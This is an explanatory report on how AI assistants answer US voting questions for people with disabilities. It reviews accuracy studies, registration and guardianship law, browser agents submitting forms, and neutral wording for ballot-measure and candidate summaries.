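The choice of assistant also matters, because the major assistants are not equally accurate. ChatGPT did better than Claude in the institute's study, Forum AI's study and the October test. These studies used different questions and different versions of the assistants, so the ranking could change with the next release.

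### The missing retest

No published study appears to have repeated the disability questions on newer models, and none of the studies of voting answers appears to cover models released since October 2026. States United's question list doesn't mention disability, and neither do the institute's English questions. The closest question is from a Texan under 65 who can't vote in person. A full answer would have to explain that disability is another ground for voting by mail. The institute also asked in every state whether someone else could return a ballot. Some models wrongly suggested that anyone could, but in some states this is a crime unless the person falls within an exception.

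The fall from 61% in 2024 to 29% in 2026 doesn't show progress on disability questions, because the later study used different questions and didn't count evasion or excessive length in the same way. Its models could also search the web, whereas the training data for GPT-4 in the 2024 test ended in September 2021. Current models would very probably do better on the old questions, but how much better is unknown. The newer tests also barely covered how electronic ballots and curbside voting still vary from state to state.

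A retest would take little work, because Linzer and colleagues published all their questions and the models' answers. It should use the apps that voters use, since both the 2024 test and most of the institute's testing went through developers' connections, which can lack an app's safeguards. Testing only the model's text would miss the banner that sends Claude users to TurboVote, for example. The researchers should ask each question several times and report errors, omissions and evasions separately. Otherwise a company could improve its score by having its assistant refuse more questions.

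### How to answer

The failures in these studies suggest a procedure for answering questions about voting rules. The assistant should establish the state and the date, open the official page, explain the rule and its exceptions, link to the page and give a phone number. The evidence supports each step, but nobody has tested the whole procedure with voters.

If the voter hasn't named a state, the assistant should ask for it before giving any rule, but it rarely needs to know more. For a polling place or congressional district, it can link to the state's lookup tool, where the voter can enter an address without sharing it with an AI company. It can also explain that a rule is different for people with disabilities and let the voter decide whether that applies to them, so it doesn't need to ask about a diagnosis.

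The assistant should work out today's date and the next election the question could refer to, then name that election in its answer so that the voter can correct a wrong guess. In the institute's study, DeepSeek's model gave 2024 election dates 15 times and treated 2025 as the current election year in 36 answers.

The next step is to retrieve the state's current page rather than rely on what the model learned in training. In the institute's study, only about a third of the answers without citations were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* supports this step more directly. When researchers gave models relevant summaries from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, the best score rose from 0.27 to 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1.

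More sources don't guarantee a better answer. In the institute's study, GPT-5.5 cited 867 sources, 95% of them from governments. Gemini cited 2,648, only 38% of them from governments, and was almost as accurate. Election offices sometimes leave outdated pages and documents online, so the assistant should check which election a page refers to. If two official pages conflict, it should tell the voter and suggest calling the election office.

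The hardest part is deciding how much to include. In the 2024 test, overlong answers counted as failures and the extra details contained errors, while the institute marked answers down for leaving out deadlines and exceptions. A good answer can satisfy both by stating the rule in the first sentence and then adding only what this voter needs to know to cast a ballot that counts, such as a deadline, a required document or a way to fix a mistake. The assistant can then offer to explain more. If the law requires something that is often missing in practice, such as an accessible entrance, the assistant should also suggest calling ahead.

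An answer in Spanish should include the same deadlines and exceptions as one in English. Developers can check this by comparing the two answers, as the institute did.

The assistant should link to the specific page that supports its answer, and open that page before sharing the link. In 2024, 45% of answers to requests for reliable sources contained incorrect information, including web addresses that didn't work and an organization that didn't exist. Norden said that many of the broken links in the Brennan Center's study led to federal pages that the Trump administration had taken down.

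The assistant should give voters the election office's phone number so they can ask a person, which matters most to people who find websites hard to use. It should copy the number from the official page to avoid mistakes like Llama's in 2024, when it gave a Medford voter the number of the city's electrical department instead of its election office. A deaf voter may prefer email, so the assistant should also give an email address if the page has one.

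### The Louisiana question

In the 2024 test, a Louisiana voter with a disability asked whether they could receive an absentee ballot electronically. GPT-4 wrongly answered that "Louisiana does not provide electronic absentee ballots." The state emailed ballots to voters with disabilities. A blind voter who believed the answer might have asked someone else to mark a paper ballot, giving up a secret vote, or might not have voted.

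A voter who asked two more chatbots and went with the majority would still have got the wrong answer. Mixtral also said that Louisiana didn't send ballots electronically, and it wrongly gave the deadline for requesting a ballot as the day before the election. The deadline was the fourth day before, except for voters with proof of an unexpected hospital stay. Claude correctly said that the voter could get a ballot by email, but wrongly added that it had to be returned by post. Louisiana also accepted ballots returned by fax or by hand.

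The correct answer was on the Louisiana Secretary of State's page about absentee voting. Under the rules at the time of the test, a good reply would have been:

> Yes, Louisiana can email an absentee ballot to a voter with a disability. For the November election, your request is due by the fourth day before Election Day. A later deadline applies only if you're unexpectedly in the hospital and can send proof. You can return the ballot by mail, by fax or by hand. I just read this on the Secretary of State's "Vote Absentee" page. Here are the link and the office's phone number. Would you like me to check what you need to send with your request?

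The reply starts with the answer, so a voter using a screen reader hears it right away. It includes the hospital exception because without it someone might give up after an emergency, and it keeps that exception separate so nobody else relies on the later date. The final question matters because a state may ask for proof of disability or a separate form, and missing either could delay the ballot. Louisiana may have changed its rules since 2024, so an assistant should open the page again before reusing this wording.

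If the page won't open, the assistant shouldn't answer from what the model learned in training, which is how GPT-4 could have produced a confident no. It can explain that some states email ballots to voters with disabilities, that it couldn't confirm Louisiana's current rule, and that the Secretary of State's office can. The developer needs to keep a checked list of election office phone numbers so that the assistant can provide the right one even when it can't reach the office's website.

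## Helping a person register

Everyone who registers to vote signs a statement that they are eligible, usually under penalty of perjury. An AI assistant can explain the form and type in the answers, but the voter has to supply the facts and make the statement. Only an election official or a court can decide whether the voter qualifies.

### Eligibility and guardianship

The assistant can list the state's requirements, such as citizenship, age and residence, and ask the applicant about each one. It shouldn't use a saved profile to answer for them. A noncitizen who wrongly claims citizenship on the form risks prosecution and deportation, so a browser agent must never tick that box just because most of its users are citizens.

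*Disenfranchisement Creep* (2026), an article in the Virginia Law Review, explains that federal law lets each state decide whether people lose the right to vote because of mental incapacity, and that their rules differ widely. Most of these rules depend on guardianship, a court order giving another person power over some or all of an adult's decisions. A full guardianship covers nearly all decisions, while a limited one covers only those the order lists, such as decisions about money.

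The Center for American Progress' *Democracy Denied for Disabled Americans* estimates, using data from only some states, that about 1.3 million American adults were under guardianship or a similar order in 2018. Judges rarely grant limited guardianships. In Virginia, an average of 96% of the guardianships granted from 2015 to 2021 were full.

The Bazelon Center (2026), a legal advocacy group, sorts state laws into five types in its guide for voters with mental disabilities. The state counts for these types add up to more than 50 because some states have more than one type of law.

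| Who can't vote under state law | States | What an assistant can tell someone under guardianship |
|---|---|---|
| People under guardianship or whom a court has found incompetent | 14 | The order may have removed your vote without mentioning it. Check before you register. |
| People whom a court has specifically found unable to vote | 21 and Washington, D.C. | You can vote unless a court has ruled that you can't. |
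| People who are "non compos mentis" (not of sound mind) | 4 | The meaning differs by state. Ask the election office. |
| "Idiots", "insane persons" or people "of unsound mind" | 7 | Officials rarely enforce these words. Check whether a court order mentions voting. |
| Nobody, on grounds of disability | 10 | Guardianship doesn't affect your right to vote. |

The Center for American Progress counted only nine states that bar people under guardianship from voting, including Virginia, whose law has since changed. Counts differ partly because some attorneys general have read their state's ban narrowly.

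An assistant that quotes a state constitution can be wrong about who may vote, so the election office's current guidance is a safer source. Maine's constitution still bars people under guardianship "for reasons of mental illness" from voting, although a federal court struck down that ban in 2001. Voters declined to delete the words in 2023, by 53.4% to 46.6%. In Missouri, a federal appeals court held in 2007 that judges could let a person under guardianship keep the right to vote despite the constitution's wording. Two years later, a Missouri court ruled that it did not have that power, according to the National Disability Rights Network's *Voting Rights of Individuals Subject to Guardianship* (2023).

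### What federal law says about diagnosis

According to the Justice Department, the Americans with Disabilities Act forbids states to disqualify people from voting as a group because of an intellectual or mental health disability or because they have a guardian. States also can't hold them to a higher standard of capacity than other voters. But this guidance isn't binding, and courts have tested few of the state bans that seem to conflict with it.

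The leading case on voting bans for people under guardianship is *Doe v. Rowe*, decided in Maine in 2001. Three women under full guardianship sued because no judge had considered whether they could vote or warned them that they might lose that right. The court held that Maine's ban violated both the Constitution and the Americans with Disabilities Act. A federal appeals court has since suggested that any ban without an individual inquiry would be unlawful, but it didn't strike down the Missouri ban it was reviewing.

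The National Disability Rights Network argues that competence tests for people with disabilities may violate the Voting Rights Act, which bans literacy tests and unequal standards for voters. No court has decided whether they do. One federal court applied the rule on unequal standards to college students in 1974, while another held in 2006 that the rule covers only racial discrimination.

### How courts judge capacity

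Some states ask whether a person understands voting. Wisconsin judges can take away the right to vote from someone who is "incapable of understanding the objective of the elective process". Researchers turned a similar standard from the Maine case into a set of questions, the Competence Assessment Tool for Voting, and tested them on people with dementia. The National Disability Rights Network found no state that had adopted the tool.

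Other states ask only whether the person can communicate a desire to vote, with or without help. The American Bar Association recommended this standard in 2007, and California, Maine, Maryland, Nevada, New Mexico and Washington have adopted versions of it. Charles Sabatino, who directed the association's commission on aging, compared voting to riding a bicycle, because you find out whether someone can do it by letting them try. A person who can't make a choice even with help won't complete a ballot.

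That comparison holds only if nobody else fills out the ballot for them. A judge may reasonably worry that a relative could. But any voter who depends on help faces the same risk, and taking away the vote punishes the victim. Laws against undue influence can target the relative instead.

In a Maryland case, a judge applied a knowledge test that the law doesn't contain. William Pughsley, a man with an intellectual disability who lived in a group home, told the court that he wanted to vote. The judge didn't let his parents help him during his testimony. When asked to name a Republican who might run for president, he said "Biden". The judge decided that he lacked a "base level of understanding of the political process".

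In June 2025 Maryland's appeals court threw out the ruling and sent the case back for a new decision (Beachley, 2025, *In the Matter of Pughsley*). The court explained that state law requires only that a person be able to communicate a desire to vote, and that Pughsley was entitled to help communicating it.

### Why an assistant shouldn't test a user

The National Disability Rights Network opposes capacity tests, but says that if states use them, only qualified professionals should give them, and only as part of a guardianship case. It rules out testing by election officials and care-facility staff, and an AI assistant has even less authority to test someone than they do. The Bazelon Center reports that some officials have refused to register people who had guardians or lived in institutions, or have made residents of institutions take exams that other voters didn't have to take.

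A chat would also be a poor test. Pughsley went silent when the judge asked him two questions at once about why voting mattered, but he named Obama as his favorite president when his parents' lawyer asked simpler questions. Someone who types short answers or communicates through a picture board could look equally confused to a language model.

An assistant can do harm by wrongly telling someone either that they can vote or that they can't. Maria Town, who leads the American Association of People with Disabilities, helped register residents of an Ohio group home and said that many of those under guardianship "had no idea that they could still vote" (Garcia, 2026, *Virginia restores the right to vote for people under guardianship*). An assistant would spread the same mistake if it said that having dementia or Down syndrome takes away the right to vote. But if it tells everyone that they're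 eligible, someone who has lost that right by court order may sign a false statement when registering.

The assistant shouldn't ask about guardianship just because a user mentions a disability. If the user brings up a guardian, it can explain the state's rule and ask whether a court has ruled on their right to vote. A user who doesn't know can ask the guardian or the court clerk for a copy of the order. The state's protection and advocacy agency, which provides legal help to people with disabilities, can explain what the order means. The assistant should not try to look up the order. In July 2026, Wisconsin's Supreme Court kept such records confidential, according to Law Forward's *Wisconsin Supreme Court Protects Privacy and Rights of Voters Under Guardianship*.

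### Deadline and where to register

For federal elections, states can't close registration more than 30 days before Election Day. Many have separate deadlines for applying online, by mail and in person, and some let people register on Election Day. The assistant should give the deadline for the method the voter can use. For example, someone who can't print a form at home may need the online or in-person deadline rather than the postmark deadline.

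State-funded programs that mainly serve people with disabilities must offer voter registration, as public assistance offices do. The Justice Department explains that if staff visit a client at home, they must offer it there too. An assistant can tell users they can ask a caseworker for the form, which may be easier than finding a printer or a ride. The caseworker must follow the neutrality rules for registration agencies when helping.

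The agency must normally send a completed form to election officials within ten days, or within five if it accepts the form in the last five days before the deadline. For a federal election, the form is on time if the agency accepts it by the deadline, even if it reaches the election office later. The voter should ask for a dated receipt.

### Documents and proof of citizenship

In most states, applicants only have to swear on the form that they are citizens. But South Dakota and Utah now require a document such as a passport or birth certificate to register for state and local elections, according to the Brennan Center's *State Voting Laws Roundup* (2026). People who don't provide one can vote only in federal elections. An assistant relying on last year's rules could tell a Utah voter that a signature is enough, and the voter might not discover the mistake until a ballot arrived with only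 federal races on it.

Utah is also checking people who are already registered. Those who get a notice have 30 days to send proof before the state removes them from the rolls. A blind person may need someone to read the notice aloud, and an assistant that does so should start with the deadline.

A Florida law that takes effect in 2027 will require proof of citizenship from almost anyone who registers without a driver's license, because officials will check applications against motor vehicle records. If the name on that document differs from the name on their ID, they will also need proof of the name change. People who can't drive because of a disability will therefore face an extra step, and getting a birth certificate takes time and usually money. About 21 million citizens lack ready access to such documents, according to the Brennan Center's *States Already Enacting Harmful SAVE Act Policies*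 (2026).

The rules also vary with how a person registers. As of early 2026, Ohio required documentary proof of citizenship only from people registering at a motor vehicle office, while Wyoming required it from new voters and from people updating a registration, according to Ballotpedia's *Documentary proof of citizenship for voting*. An assistant could discourage an Ohio voter by wrongly saying the mail form requires a passport.

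Court rulings can change proof-of-citizenship rules at short notice. A judge blocked Ohio's rule, but an appeals court revived it in September 2026, weeks before the midterms (Knutson, 2026, *Appeals court greenlights Ohio GOP’s voter registration proof of citizenship requirement*). In June another judge permanently blocked President Trump's order requiring proof of citizenship (ABC News, 2026, *Judge permanently blocks Trump EO requiring proof of citizenship to vote*). That ruling didn't remove the states' own requirements. The Supreme Court scheduled argument over Arizona's requirement for December 8, 2026 (Hupka, 2026, *The Supreme Court is hearing another big voting rights case*). An assistant should mention any court case that could change the rule before the deadline.

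The assistant can explain which documents the state accepts and how to order them. It doesn't need to see a passport or birth certificate to do that, so the voter should send copies only to the election office.

### The form and the website

An assistant can explain each question in plain words and put the voter's answers in the right boxes. It should copy the name and address exactly as the voter gives them and ask about anything that looks wrong. It shouldn't choose a political party for the voter or leave one selected just because the website filled it in.

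Many states let people register online only if they have a driver's license or state ID card, because the motor vehicle office already has their signature. People without either have to print a paper form or get one from an office. The team behind the federal website Vote.gov has worked on a tool that would replace the more than 20 pages of instructions for the national mail form with those for the voter's own state. The tool should also work better with screen readers, according to USAGov's *Making vote.gov accessible to all voters*.

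Some registration websites still don't work properly with screen readers or without a mouse. In April 2026 the Justice Department gave state and local governments another year to meet a technical standard, the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines 2.1 at level AA. Governments serving at least 50,000 people now have until April 26, 2027, and smaller ones have until April 26, 2028, according to the Election Assistance Commission's *Compliance Dates Extended for DOJ Rule on Accessibility of Web Content* (2026). The commission says the standard may apply to online registration systems.

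The general duty to make election websites accessible still applies during the delay. In 2023, before the technical rule existed, the Justice Department found that four Texas counties had violated the Americans with Disabilities Act because people with vision or manual disabilities couldn't use their election websites.

A browser agent can help a voter get past a badly built page. If it works from an image of the screen, it may be able to fill in a box that a screen reader can't identify. But a blind voter then can't use the screen reader to verify what the agent entered, so they should have another way to do it, such as calling the election office or asking someone they trust.

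### Signature

A voter who can't write a full signature can still register. The national mail form accepts a mark in place of a signature and has a space to identify anyone who helped an applicant unable to sign. California accepts a mark if a witness writes the voter's name beside it. It also accepts a signature stamp from someone whose disability prevents them from writing. Other states have their own rules about witnesses and whether a helper may sign, so the assistant should find the state's instructions before the voter marks the form.

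Software can't be the witness or helper the form asks for, and it shouldn't generate a signature or paste in an old one. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit upheld a Texas rule requiring an original ink signature, in a case about a web app from the nonprofit Vote.org that let applicants photograph their signatures. A voter with limited use of their hands should ask whether the office will compare this signature with the one on an absentee ballot envelope, because a mark on one and a stamp on the other may not match.

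### When a browser agent submits the form

Many states regulate people who collect other people's registration forms. In Florida, organizations and most individuals who collect forms must register with the state and deliver the forms within ten days. In Texas, people who collect completed forms generally need a county appointment as a volunteer deputy registrar. Legislators wrote these rules because a collector could lose, delay or alter a form before it reached the election office.

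No court appears to have decided whether laws on collecting other people's voter registration forms apply to browser agents. When a voter tells an agent to fill in the form on the state's own website and approves the submission, the best reading is that the voter is submitting the form with a tool, since nobody collects it along the way.

The risk is greater if the company gathers answers in its own app and sends them to the state later, because the company holds the voter's application in the meantime. Florida's definition also covers soliciting applications, so an assistant that urges every user to register might be covered even if it never handles a form. A staff member who uses an agent to register ten care-home residents may also be a collector. Section 208 protects a resident's choice of helper, but courts disagree about how far states may regulate those helpers.

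Companies can reduce the risk by sending each form straight to the official website during the conversation and keeping no copy. They should still get legal advice in each state. If a website forbids automated tools or requires proof that a person is present, the agent should stop and let the voter or the voter's chosen helper take over.

A request such as "register me to vote" isn't enough permission to submit. The agent should stop at the last page, read back every entry and read out the full statement that the voter is about to swear to. It should read the entries from the page itself, because repeating what the voter said earlier wouldn't reveal a typing mistake. Then it can ask:

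> I haven't sent this yet. By submitting it, you swear that everything I just read is true, including that you're a US citizen. Do you want to change anything, hear it again or submit it?

The voter should press the final button if they can. If they can't, the agent should ask whether to submit the registration and do so only if the voter clearly agrees. Silence, or an "okay" after a long passage, isn't clear agreement, so the agent should ask again in fewer words.

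### Confirmation

A receipt shows that the website accepted the form, but an election official still has to approve it. The assistant should say "your application has been sent" and explain how to find out whether it was approved. It can give the voter the confirmation number and suggest a date to check the state's registration page or call the election office. That date should leave time to correct a mistake before the deadline.

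### Ten days before a deadline in Virginia

Suppose a man in Roanoke, Virginia, wants to vote in 2027. He has an intellectual disability and has been under limited guardianship since 2023, because someone tried to cheat him out of his savings. He has no driver's license, and registration closes in ten days. He asks an assistant whether he can still register.

Until recently, a guardianship order might have prevented a person from registering. The League of Women Voters of Virginia (2026) told legislators about a woman with Down syndrome whose mother had sought limited guardianship to protect her from a scammer. The woman had voted before, but nobody warned them that the order would take away her right to vote, and she found out when she next went to the polls.

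Under the Code of Virginia's *Finding of lack of capacity to understand act of voting* (2026), a person now loses the right to vote for lack of capacity only if a court specifically finds, by clear and convincing evidence, that they can't understand the act of voting. On November 3, 2026, voters also approved a constitutional amendment, summarized in Akin Gump's *HB 963 / SB 6* (2026), that replaces the ban on "mentally incompetent" voters with a similar standard. The assistant can therefore tell the man that having a guardian for his money doesn't by itself stop him from voting.

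But his order is older than the new law, so election records may still list him as disqualified. He should call the Roanoke registrar that day and ask whether they do. If there is a problem, the disAbility Law Center of Virginia can advise him on correcting the record or asking a court to restore his right to vote. A court may not act within ten days, so he should call before he starts on the form.

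The assistant should then open the state Department of Elections page and give him the exact deadline. Virginia doesn't require new voters to send proof of citizenship. If he has a state ID card, he can probably apply online. Otherwise he needs a paper form, which he can get from the registrar's office or a disability program that serves him. He will also need his Social Security number, and he should write it on the form himself or with a helper instead of typing it into the chat.

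If he wants, his guardian or a friend may help him with the form. He signs it or makes his mark. With ten days left, he or someone he trusts should take it to the registrar's office and ask for a receipt, because a mailed form could arrive late or get lost.

Three days before the deadline, he should check his registration online or by phone. If it hasn't gone through, he can go to the office with his helper and ask what is missing. Virginia also lets people register in person after the deadline, through Election Day, and cast a provisional ballot, which officials set aside until they confirm that the voter is eligible. He shouldn't rely on this, because any dispute over his guardianship would then have to be settled after he voted.

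## Explaining what is on the ballot

Ballot measures are usually harder than candidate races, because they are often written in legal language and have no party labels to help voters decide. An AI assistant can put a measure into simpler words, but its choice of words can change how people vote.

### What plain language does

In 2008 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which does research for federal voting-system standards, tested ballot instructions on 45 people in Maryland, Michigan and Georgia. Each person voted on two touch-screen ballots with the same layout, one with instructions in wording from real American ballots and the other with instructions in plain language (Redish, Chisnell and colleagues, 2008, *Report of Findings*). Half started with the traditional ballot and half with the plain one. The researchers told everyone which votes to cast, so they could count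 any other vote as an error.

On average, participants cast 15.5 of 18 votes correctly on the traditional ballot and 16.1 on the plain one. They made 112 errors on the traditional ballot and 84 on the plain one, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.07). The gap is wider for the first ballot each person used. People who began with the traditional ballot averaged 14.4 correct votes on it, while scores on the plain ballot averaged about 16 whether people used it first or second. Real voters see only one ballot, so this comparison is closer to an election, though it is based on about 22 people in each group.

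*Plain Language Makes a Difference When People Vote* (Redish, Chisnell and colleagues, 2010) found that people with less education made more errors, and that 37 of the 45 participants preferred the plain-language ballot. Participants also liked small changes in wording. One found "keep" clearer than "retain" in a question about a judge, and others preferred "for/against" to "accept/reject".

Nobody in the study was older than 61, and the researchers left audio ballots and voters with low literacy to future research. Plain wording also couldn't make up for knowledge that people lacked. When told to change their vote for state senator, nine people using the traditional ballot and seven using the plain one changed their vote for US senator instead.

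### Hard questions and skipped votes

Ballot questions are much harder to read than most instructions. Statewide questions from 2017 to 2025 required an average of 18 years of education, according to Ballotpedia's *Ballot measure readability analyses*, and the 2025 average was 21. These figures come from the Flesch-Kincaid formula:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

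Long sentences and long words raise the grade without limit, which is how the questions written by Colorado's board came to average 31 years of schooling. The formula doesn't measure whether an idea is difficult or a sentence makes sense. The Center for Civic Design's *What we know about writing ballot questions that give voters confidence* warns that writers can easily improve a score without making the question clearer. A developer can use the formula to find bad sentences, but a good score doesn't show that a summary is clear.

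Parker (2024) found that 140 measures in the 2022 elections had an average reading grade level of 18.5, while most American adults read at or below an eighth-grade level. She argues that this gap particularly harms people with learning disabilities.

When a ballot question is hard to read, some voters leave it blank, which political scientists call roll-off. *Ballot Question Readability and Roll-Off* (Reilly and Richey, 2011) scored 1,211 statewide questions from 1997 to 2007 and found more roll-off on those that were harder to read. Readability had more influence than any other factor in the model except whether the measure appeared in a primary or a special election, according to Ballotpedia's *Ballot measure readability scores, 2026* (2026). The study used state totals, so it can't show which voters skipped a question or why. It also couldn't detect people who guessed at the meaning and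 voted against their own wishes. An assistant could help both the people who skip questions and those who guess wrong.

### Simpler wording can move votes

Making a measure easier to read may also make it more popular. In two experiments that The Journalist's Resource's *Ballot measures* (2022) summarizes, Ohio voters considered real measures from other states that had received little publicity. They were more likely to vote yes when the measure used common words. Jargon led them to vote no or skip the question. The researchers suggest that wording could be the strongest influence on people who know nothing else about a measure, according to Wayne (2024), in *Yes, No, or No Idea?*

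An assistant that simplifies obscure measures might therefore increase the yes vote slightly. It should still replace the jargon, because someone who votes no out of confusion hasn't rejected the policy, but it should explain what a no vote would do as clearly as what a yes vote would do.

The way a number is expressed can slant a summary too. In another experiment, 60% of participants supported a school tax described as an extra "one cent per dollar", but only a third supported it when it was described as "a 22 percent increase". Both descriptions can be accurate, since adding one cent to a rate of 4.5 cents per dollar raises it by about 22%. The assistant should give the old and new rates, then the difference in tax on a purchase of, say, $100.

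### What AI rewriting adds

AI simplification modestly improves people's understanding of legal text. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), 4,563 people read either an original text or an AI-simplified version and then answered multiple-choice questions. Those who read the simplified version scored 3.9 percentage points higher overall, with gains of 14.6 points for biomedical articles and 3.5 points for legal texts.

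Readers also like simplified text even when it loses some of its meaning. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), participants found the AI version easier to understand in 73 of 92 comparisons. The researchers still had experts edit the AI's text because simplifying it could make the science less accurate.

The test closest to a voter's situation used real ballot measures. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher (2025) asked 1,463 California voters questions about one of three propositions in October 2024. Half could consult the official voter guide, and the other half could ask a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which took its answers from the same guide.

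The chatbot made no difference on basic questions, whose answers were on the guide's first pages. On questions that required further reading, it cut the error rate from 24.3% to 10.6%. It also reduced the share of wrong answers that people felt highly certain of, from about 25% to 11%, which matters for voters who can't easily check what they hear.

The benefit was gone a week later, when the two groups scored about the same without the guide or the chatbot. People could ask the chatbot the quiz questions directly, so the first result may reflect how well it found answers more than what people learned. An assistant should therefore be available while the voter is deciding, or help the voter make notes to bring along. The sample was young and well educated, with an average age of 38, and the paper reports no results for people with disabilities.

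### A procedure for measures

The assistant should start with the official text for the right election. States reuse measure numbers, so a search for "Question 1" may find one from another year. The question on the ballot is often only a summary, so the assistant should also read the full measure and any official analysis.

The assistant should then name the measure's subject and explain what a yes vote and a no vote would each do. The Center for Civic Design recommends this because people with firm opinions can still struggle to tell which vote matches their view. A no vote usually leaves the law as it is, but the assistant shouldn't assume so, because in a referendum on a law the legislature has just passed, a no vote can block that law.

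A measure's effects are the changes its text would make, such as raising the minimum wage. Arguments are predictions or judgments, such as a claim that the higher wage will eliminate jobs. The assistant should attribute each argument to the people who make it and official cost estimates to the office that produced them, because those estimates are predictions too.

Giving both sides equal space may not influence voters equally. In two survey experiments by Dyck and Pearson-Merkowitz, described by The Journalist's Resource, a short argument against a measure cut support by 9 to 24 percentage points, while arguments in favor had much smaller effects. Participants heard only one side, so the experiments don't show what happens when people hear both. The safest approach is for an assistant to explain what the measure would do first, offer the arguments separately, and never give only one side's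 case unless the voter asks for it.

The last step is to check the summary against the original measure. The summary should include every condition and exception that affects the voter's choice, and everything in it should be based on the measure.

Maryland's 2024 ballot question on reproductive freedom proposed an amendment under which the state "may not, directly or indirectly, deny, burden, or abridge the right" unless it has a compelling interest and uses the least restrictive means. By the Flesch-Kincaid formula, understanding the full sentence takes about 24 years of education. The center suggested adding that a vote in favor "creates a right to reproductive liberty in Maryland". That line is far clearer, but on its own it omits the exception. It also changes the original's "confirms" to "creates", which someone who thinks the right already exists would object to.

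The center meant its line to follow the full question, so voters would see both. An assistant that reads out only a summary has to include the exception:

> A vote in favor puts a right to reproductive liberty in Maryland's constitution. The state could limit that right only for a very strong reason, and only in the least restrictive way. A vote against leaves the constitution as it is.

Changing "may not … unless" to "could … only" removes the negative without changing the rule.

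Because everyone in a state votes on the same text, developers can write the summary in advance and have a lawyer, a supporter and an opponent check it. Michigan's rules for official summaries are a useful standard. According to the State Bar of Michigan, summaries must use words with common everyday meanings, avoid creating prejudice for or against the proposal and, for statewide proposals, stay within 100 words.

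### A worked example

Proposition 33, on California's November 2024 ballot, would have repealed the Costa-Hawkins Rental Housing Act, which limits local rent control, so a yes vote was a vote to allow more rent control. Someone who disliked rent control could easily hear "repeal" and vote yes by mistake.

A faithful summary fits within Michigan's 100 words:

> Proposition 33 is about rent control, which means limits on rent. State law now stops cities and counties from limiting rents on single-family homes and newer housing. It also stops them from limiting the rent landlords set for a new tenant. A yes vote ends those state rules, so cities and counties could control more rents. It also stops the state from limiting local rent control in the future. A no vote keeps the state rules. Cities and counties could still use the kinds of rent control the law allows now.

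If the voter wants to hear the arguments, the assistant can add:

> Supporters say the measure would ease the housing crisis and protect tenants. Opponents say it could discourage people from building and investing in housing.

Now compare a summary that favors a yes vote:

> Proposition 33 scraps an outdated law and finally protects tenants from soaring rents. A no vote keeps rents high.

"Outdated", "finally" and "soaring" are campaign language. The summary also presents the supporters' prediction as fact. The measure wouldn't protect any tenant unless a city or county had rules that did, and nobody can be certain how rents would change after a no vote. The summary also leaves out the opponents' case.

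The next summary favors a no vote and is harder to catch:

> A yes vote repeals the Costa-Hawkins Rental Housing Act. A no vote keeps current state protections. Opponents warn that the measure could hold back new housing, but supporters disagree.

The summary never mentions rent control, so a tenant can't tell what a yes vote would do, even though nothing in it is plainly false. "Protections" sounds good, but readers can't tell from the word that the law protects landlords from local rent limits. The summary gives a reason only for the opponents' position. "Warn" also implies that the danger is real, which "say" would not. Careful writers can miss this too. Ash and colleagues write that critics of this measure "warn" while proponents "view".

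A check for false statements would catch the first summary but might miss the problem in the second. A reviewer who supports the measure would probably spot that problem at once.

### Describing candidates

The assistant should take the list of candidates from the official sample ballot for the voter's address. States United points out that the candidates differ from place to place and change with every election, so a list from an old web page may be incomplete. The assistant should say how many candidates there are and mention the write-in option if the ballot has one.

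Before describing any candidate, an AI assistant should explain in one sentence what the office does. The people who mixed up the two senators in the 2008 experiment needed that explanation more than simpler instructions.

The assistant can then use one template for every candidate, with the facts in the same order:

| Fact | How to give it |
|---|---|
| Name and party | Exactly as they appear on the ballot |
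| Current job and public offices held | Titles and dates, without "experienced" or "career politician" |
| Position on each issue the voter named | One sentence per issue, with any recorded vote |
| Source | The official record or the candidate's own material, identified as such |
| Missing information | What the assistant looked for and couldn't find |

Giving each fact one sentence keeps the candidates' entries close to equal in length. A much longer entry is worth rechecking, because the assistant may have added a second argument for that candidate or searched harder for information about them. If the voter asks for more about one candidate, the assistant can answer and offer the same detail about the others.

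When an assistant can't find a candidate's position on an issue, it should say where it looked, as in "I found nothing about buses on her website or in the county's candidate guide." "She has no position on buses" may be false, because it makes a claim about the candidate rather than the search. The assistant should say that a candidate declined to answer a questionnaire only if it has a source.

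Gaps in information usually hurt less prominent candidates. Tech Policy Press' *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* reports that a Dutch authority found chatbots recommended local parties significantly less often than national ones in the March 2026 municipal elections. The article attributes this to the chatbots' relative lack of information about local parties. An assistant can't fix this by treating the facts it finds equally. It should look for each candidate's own website and for local candidate forums before it reports that information is missing.

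### The order of the list

An item's position on a ballot can affect the result. Augenblick and Nicholson studied elections in San Diego County, California, from 1992 to 2002, when the same measure could appear in different positions on different ballots. On average, measures came after 27 other items. The Journalist's Resource reports that if they had been at the top, the share of no votes would have been 3.2 percentage points lower and 24 measures that failed would have passed.

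Voters also skipped more contests toward the end of the ballot and were more likely to pick the first candidate listed. The 3.2 points are the effect of fatigue on votes against ballot measures, not the share of votes a candidate gains from being first.

A list heard aloud may favor different candidates than a printed one. Someone reading a printed list can stop at the first acceptable name, which helps candidates near the top (a primacy effect). A listener often waits until the end of the list to choose, when the names heard last are the easiest to remember (a recency effect). This effect could be stronger for a voter with memory difficulties. The experiments on ballot wording used screens, so they can't show how large the recency effect is on an audio ballot.

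The assistant should read the names in the order on the voter's own ballot. Candidates in good positions still have an advantage, but the assistant isn't choosing who gets it. A blind voter who hears a name third can also find it third on the ballot. Shuffling the names for each voter would spread the advantage more evenly, but it could cause marking errors, which are worse. If no official ballot order is available yet, the assistant can shuffle the list and tell the voter that the order on the ballot may differ.

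To make the voter's choice depend less on memory, the assistant should keep each entry short, repeat any name on request and reread only the names before the voter chooses. Someone preparing at home may also want to study the measures first, before getting tired, and save the rest for another day. The voter should choose the order, because an assistant that always started with measures could increase support for them.

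### Easy-read explanations

Plain language is for the general public. Easy language, often known as easy read, is a simpler form for people with cognitive or reading disabilities, as *SimplifyMyText* (2025) explains. It typically gives one idea per line and often adds pictures. Proposition 33 might become:

> Rent control means a limit on rent.
> Right now, the state stops cities from limiting some rents.
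> Yes means cities can limit more rents if they want to.
> No means the state's rules stay.

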